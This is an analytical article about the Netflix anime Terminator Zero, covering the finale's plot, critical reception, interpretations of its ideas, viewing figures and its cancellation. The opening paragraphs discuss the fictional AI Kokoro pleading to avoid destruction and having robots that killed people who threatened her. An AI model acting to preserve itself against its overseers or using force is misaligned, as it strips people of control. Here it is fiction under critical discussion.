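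Kokoro isn't a neutral witness either, because she wants to live and Kenta can kill her. Now speaking with one voice, she tells him what she has learned from his father and asks him to trust her. If Kudō is right about dialogue, Kenta should be careful, because a moving speech could make her seem more human than she is. He has also watched her robots overrun an army. But she has kept Skynet's missiles off Japan, and if he destroys her, nobody will stop the next ones.

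For most of the season, Kokoro demands that Malcolm prove humanity is worth saving. Kenta, a boy, must then decide whether she is worth saving, with much less to go on. She could study the whole human record and keep putting off her verdict, while he has a few minutes and two witnesses who both want something from him. She also needs him to trust a promise he can't check, though she objected when Malcolm asked for her trust without telling her how he knew about the attack. She had asked Malcolm to name one good thing humanity had done for the world. If asked the same about herself, she can point to the cities of Japan, which are still standing.

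The fact that Kokoro doesn't use force against Kenta may be better evidence than her speech. She sends a crowd of 1NNOs after the Terminator, and according to The Mary Sue, she appeals to Kenta after they have destroyed it. If they can still reach him, she could order them to drag him away from the trigger or kill him, as they have killed other people who threatened her. She talks to him instead. She may be unable to get to him in time, but if she can, this is the first time since she went online that she has let a human make a decision that could destroy her.

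Kenta lets Kokoro live. This decision is hard to reverse, because the EMP is in a building full of her robots and he may never get near it again. But setting it off would leave Japan defenceless at once, while the danger from Kokoro might never come. He could reasonably spare her even if he believed none of her speech. The Lees still mistrust her enough to flee underground with Eiko and Misaki. Kokoro lets them go, and as she watches them leave, a 1NNO brings her the Terminator's head as a present. She also blocks Skynet's new attacks on Japan.

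## What critics and viewers made of it

Most critics liked *Terminator Zero*. By November 2025, 87 per cent of the 30 critics' reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were positive, and Metacritic gave the series 69 out of 100, based on 11 reviews. Rotten Tomatoes counts how many critics approved, and a score of 6 out of 10 is enough, as Williams points out in *Netflix’s Terminator show has a fantastic 100% Rotten Tomatoes rating*. A mildly positive review therefore counts as much as a glowing one. Metacritic averages the scores and gives some publications more weight. Rotten Tomatoes also publishes an average rating, 7.3 out of 10, which is much closer to Metacritic's figure.

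With so few reviews, both scores moved after the premiere. Dark Horizons' *The “Terminator: Zero” Reviews Are In* reported 100 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes and 65 on Metacritic at launch. The Rotten Tomatoes score later fell, while the Metacritic score rose enough to pass *Terminator 3*, which had 66. Cameron's two films and the live-action series *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* still score higher.

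Viewers were a little less enthusiastic than critics. An earlier copy of the show's Rotten Tomatoes page gives an audience score of 79 per cent, meaning that 79 per cent of more than 250 ratings were at least three and a half stars out of five. PlayPilot, a site that collects ratings, lists an IMDb rating of 6.9 out of 10. These scores are respectable, but Tomlin was generous when he later called the reception "tremendous".

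The professional reviews also varied more than you might expect from the 87 per cent figure. In the extracts on Rotten Tomatoes, Esther Zuckerman of the New York Times says the series breathes new life into the franchise, while Ben Travers of IndieWire gives it a C and calls it "the shell of a Terminator, rather than the real thing". Josh Bell of New Scientist admires the animation but thinks it can't make up for weak storytelling and characters.

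### The Kokoro scenes

Reviewers disagreed about Malcolm's long talks with Kokoro. Kevin Cormack, who gave the series an A- at Anime News Network, at first found them extraneous and jarring because the world is falling apart while Malcolm sits in a room discussing philosophy. The seventh episode, which reveals Malcolm's past, changed his mind. He thinks everything in the plot depends on that past, and that the time spent with Kokoro drives the ending.

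Elijah Gonzalez was less patient with the talks, which he thought sometimes came too close to sophistry. His review, *Netflix’s Well-Animated Terminator Zero Starts Strong Before Breaking Down*, gave the series 6.9. It appears on The A.V. Club's site, though PlayPilot credits it to Paste Magazine. He also disliked the sudden switch to 3D computer models whenever Malcolm enters Kokoro's chamber. But he found some of the most ambitious ideas in the same scenes, including the suggestion that Skynet is an extension of humanity's warmongering.

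The site's other review, *Terminator Zero is more interested in brains than brawn*, gave the series a B+ and welcomed the extra time that eight episodes allow for big questions. But it found the plot hard to follow in places, particularly when Malcolm explains things to Kokoro.

Gonzalez is right about some of the arguments, such as Kokoro's sweeping claim about inventions. This matters less than it might, because something other than argument changes her mind. Cormack was bored early on for a different reason. Until the seventh episode, Malcolm hides his past from Kokoro and the audience learns little of it, so both spend six episodes listening to a man who won't explain how he knows what he knows. The scenes probably work better on a second viewing.

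The two critics also disagreed about length. Cormack suspected the story could have made a tighter six-episode series, and would have cut much of the children's bickering. Gonzalez found the finale rushed and somewhat incoherent, and thought another episode or two might have rescued it. Both could be right, since the last episode has to fit in Malcolm's death, Kokoro's decision, Kenta's choice and the news that Eiko is Malcolm's mother. Gonzalez says he thinks he mostly understands what is supposed to persuade a higher power to help humanity. His uncertainty is reasonable, because articles explaining the ending give different reasons for Kokoro's change of heart.

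### An American story in Japan

The move to Tokyo was popular. The A.V. Club's reviewer, who gave the series a B+, thought the move's most original effect was to raise the question of what it means, after the Second World War, for an American company's creation to attack Japan with nuclear weapons again. The series uses this history, though Kokoro stops the missiles before they land. Fox and Hayashi also praised the series on their podcast for looking beyond America.

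Several reviewers credited the shortage of guns with making the Terminator frightening again. SlashFilm's *Terminator Zero Review*, which gave the series 7 out of 10, noted that the Lees depend on Eiko far more than the Connors ever did on their protectors. The reviewer for the games and film site Gamereactor wasn't scared, because the characters kept getting away at the last second. He or she gave the series 6 out of 10 but liked the setting, and thought the references to real events such as the 1995 subway attack made it more believable.

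One American reviewer felt the setting was superficial and saw the series as an American production dressed up as an anime. The reviewer found the family thriller plot formulaic, thought the swearing didn't suit the style, and wondered what a Japanese writer would have done with the series.

The complaint about swearing applies most clearly to the English dub, for which Tomlin rewrote the dialogue himself. Gamereactor's reviewer watched mainly in Japanese and found it hard to watch such a series any other way. The complaint about the story is harder to dismiss, because the neglectful father and the children who run away were Tomlin's ideas, even though the Japanese staff could correct his details. But a father who works too much is a familiar figure in Japan too. These reviews all come from Western outlets, so they are poor evidence of whether Japanese viewers found the Lees convincing.

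### What people made of its ideas

Far Out offers the most ambitious reading, connecting the series to accelerationism. Accelerationists want to speed up technological change, and often capitalism with it. Far Out draws on Jake Chapman's documentary *Accelerate or Die!*, in which the novelist Jeanette Winterson says people are doing badly and could use an alternative intelligence working alongside them. Far Out interprets *Terminator Zero* as suggesting that AI might help humans live better and more ethical lives.

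Some of the plot supports this. No human army can stop Skynet's missiles, and Japan survives only because Malcolm has accelerated the development of AI by using technology from the future to build a second one.

However, Malcolm doesn't think that faster is better. He keeps Kokoro offline for as long as he can, and when he connects her in a hurry, she occupies Tokyo. She eventually becomes a protector because she sees Malcolm die for his son, which has little to do with the pace of technology. Skynet is also a warning against handing decisions to machines too quickly. The series supports a narrower claim, that once one dangerous AI exists, people may need another to survive it.

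SlashFilm's review calls the idea that only a supposedly good AI can stop Skynet "the thing of nightmares". That is closer to how the characters feel, since Malcolm's family runs away from Kokoro after she saves the country.

Far Out ends with Kokoro's question of how a master can free a slave and expect the two to live in harmony, which it considers too hard for any intelligence to answer. The finale gives a limited answer, in which Kenta spares Kokoro and she lets the Lees leave. The two sides avoid harming each other but don't live together.

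The podcast discusses whether Skynet or humanity is the real threat, and compares humanity's conflict with AI to earlier conflicts between people. It also covers gender in the making of AI. Malcolm builds two machines with free will, both female. One becomes his housekeeper, and he hopes the other will defend humanity.

In *Terminator: Zero's Existential Philosophy*, McGraw describes looking for something quick to watch and being surprised by the series' existentialism. Existentialists hold that people aren't born with a purpose and must each choose one. Existentialism suits Kokoro better than accelerationism does, because in the end she decides for herself what sort of machine she wants to be.

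### How many people watched

Netflix calculates a title's views by dividing the total hours watched by the running time, as its *What We Watched the Second Half of 2024* (2025) explains. One view of *Terminator Zero* could be one person watching all eight episodes or eight people each stopping after one.

In its first four days the series had 1.7 million views and came sixth on the weekly list of non-English television, according to Netflix's *Top 10 Week of Aug. 26*. Soap Central's *Why did Netflix cancel the Terminator Zero animated series?* is wrong that the series never reached a Netflix top ten. On the English list, though, *Terminator Zero* would have come tenth at best, because the ninth-placed title had 2 million views that week.

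| Period | Views | Hours watched |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August to 1 September 2024 | 1.7 million | 6.4 million |
| 29 August to 8 September 2024 | 3.0 million | About 11 million (calculated) |
| July to December 2024 | 4.8 million | 18.2 million |
| January to June 2025 | 0.5 million | 1.9 million |
| All of 2025 | 0.8 million | 3.1 million |

The calculated figure replaces a mistake in Moore's *‘Terminator Zero’ Won’t Return for Season 2 As Creator Details Cancelation Behind-The-Scenes*, which gives 3 million views but only 1.5 million hours for the launch period. The season lasts about 3.8 hours, so 1.5 million hours would make roughly 400,000 views. The hours must be wrong, because *New Terminator series with 92 Rotten Tomatoes score becomes global Netflix hit* gives 6.4 million hours for the first week alone.

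The figure of 3 million views seems reliable. It implies 1.3 million views in the second week, and Netflix's *Top 10 Week of Sept. 2* shows that a million was enough for ninth place on the non-English list.

Netflix's report covers July to December 2024, so its 4.8 million views include the first 3 million. Moore also describes the 4.8 million as coming in "the remainder of 2024", which could lead a reader to add the two figures. The total by the end of 2025 was about 5.6 million, more than half of it from the first eleven days.

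Anime Corner's *Terminator Zero Canceled at Netflix After 1 Season* ranks the series 413th on Netflix for the second half of 2024. The series accounted for about one in every 5,000 hours watched on Netflix in those six months.

Other animated series did much better. In their first two weeks, *Devil May Cry*, adapted from a video game, had 10.4 million views to *Terminator Zero*'s 3 million (*Netflix Top 10s*, 2026). Moore compares the show with *Blue Eye Samurai*, which had 11.6 million views in its launch period and won a second season even without a famous franchise behind it.

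None of these figures include pirated viewing. All eight episodes leaked online about three weeks before the release, but the copies were low-resolution and watermarked, and they seem unlikely to account for a gap this large.

### The cancellation

Netflix's Latin American social media accounts included a second season of Terminator Zero in a list of upcoming titles, and What's on Netflix reported a renewal based on that list. The post later disappeared, and Moore says the site corrected its article in late 2024.

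Tomlin told a fan on X on 13 February 2026 that Netflix had cancelled the show because "not nearly enough people watched it". TVLine's *Terminator Zero Canceled At Netflix After 1 Season, Creator Reveals* confirms the cancellation and quotes his further explanation that the series was expensive and very slow to make, so only a large audience could have justified continuing. He didn't blame Netflix, which he said had given him great creative freedom.

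He also had a theory about why the series didn't draw enough viewers. In Engadget's *Terminator Zero showrunner confirms the Netflix anime has been canceled* (2026), he says that anime fans tend to be younger and *Terminator* fans older, and that the series needed them to meet in the middle. This is plausible, since someone who saw *Terminator 2* in a cinema at fifteen was 48 when the series came out. But Netflix's public figures don't include viewers' ages, so we can't use them to test it.

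Netflix offered Tomlin two or perhaps three more episodes to finish the story. He declined because the story he wanted to tell was much longer, covering decades of war, and he thought the first season ended in a good place. Gonzalez, however, thought the finale suffered from trying to both conclude the story and set up another season. SlashFilm's reviewer had worried in 2024 that the season laid so much groundwork on a service known for cancelling shows.

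His accounts of the series' planned length vary. In August 2024, he told Lee, in *Let's Look into the Machinery of the TERMINATOR ZERO Ending*, that he had six seasons mapped out. Popverse's report from Anime NYC that month says he was aiming for five or six, and What's on Netflix's *'Terminator Zero' Season 2* (2024) mentions three to five. When he announced the cancellation, he first mentioned only the future war he had planned for seasons two and three, and then a "full five season run". Five is the best answer because it is his most recent total and fits every account except the one with six.

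Tomlin said he had written every script for the second season and outlined nearly all of the third. He had known how the series would end since before he was hired, because his pitch for the job included the final episode. He has said he may post his plans online someday or return to that world in another form.
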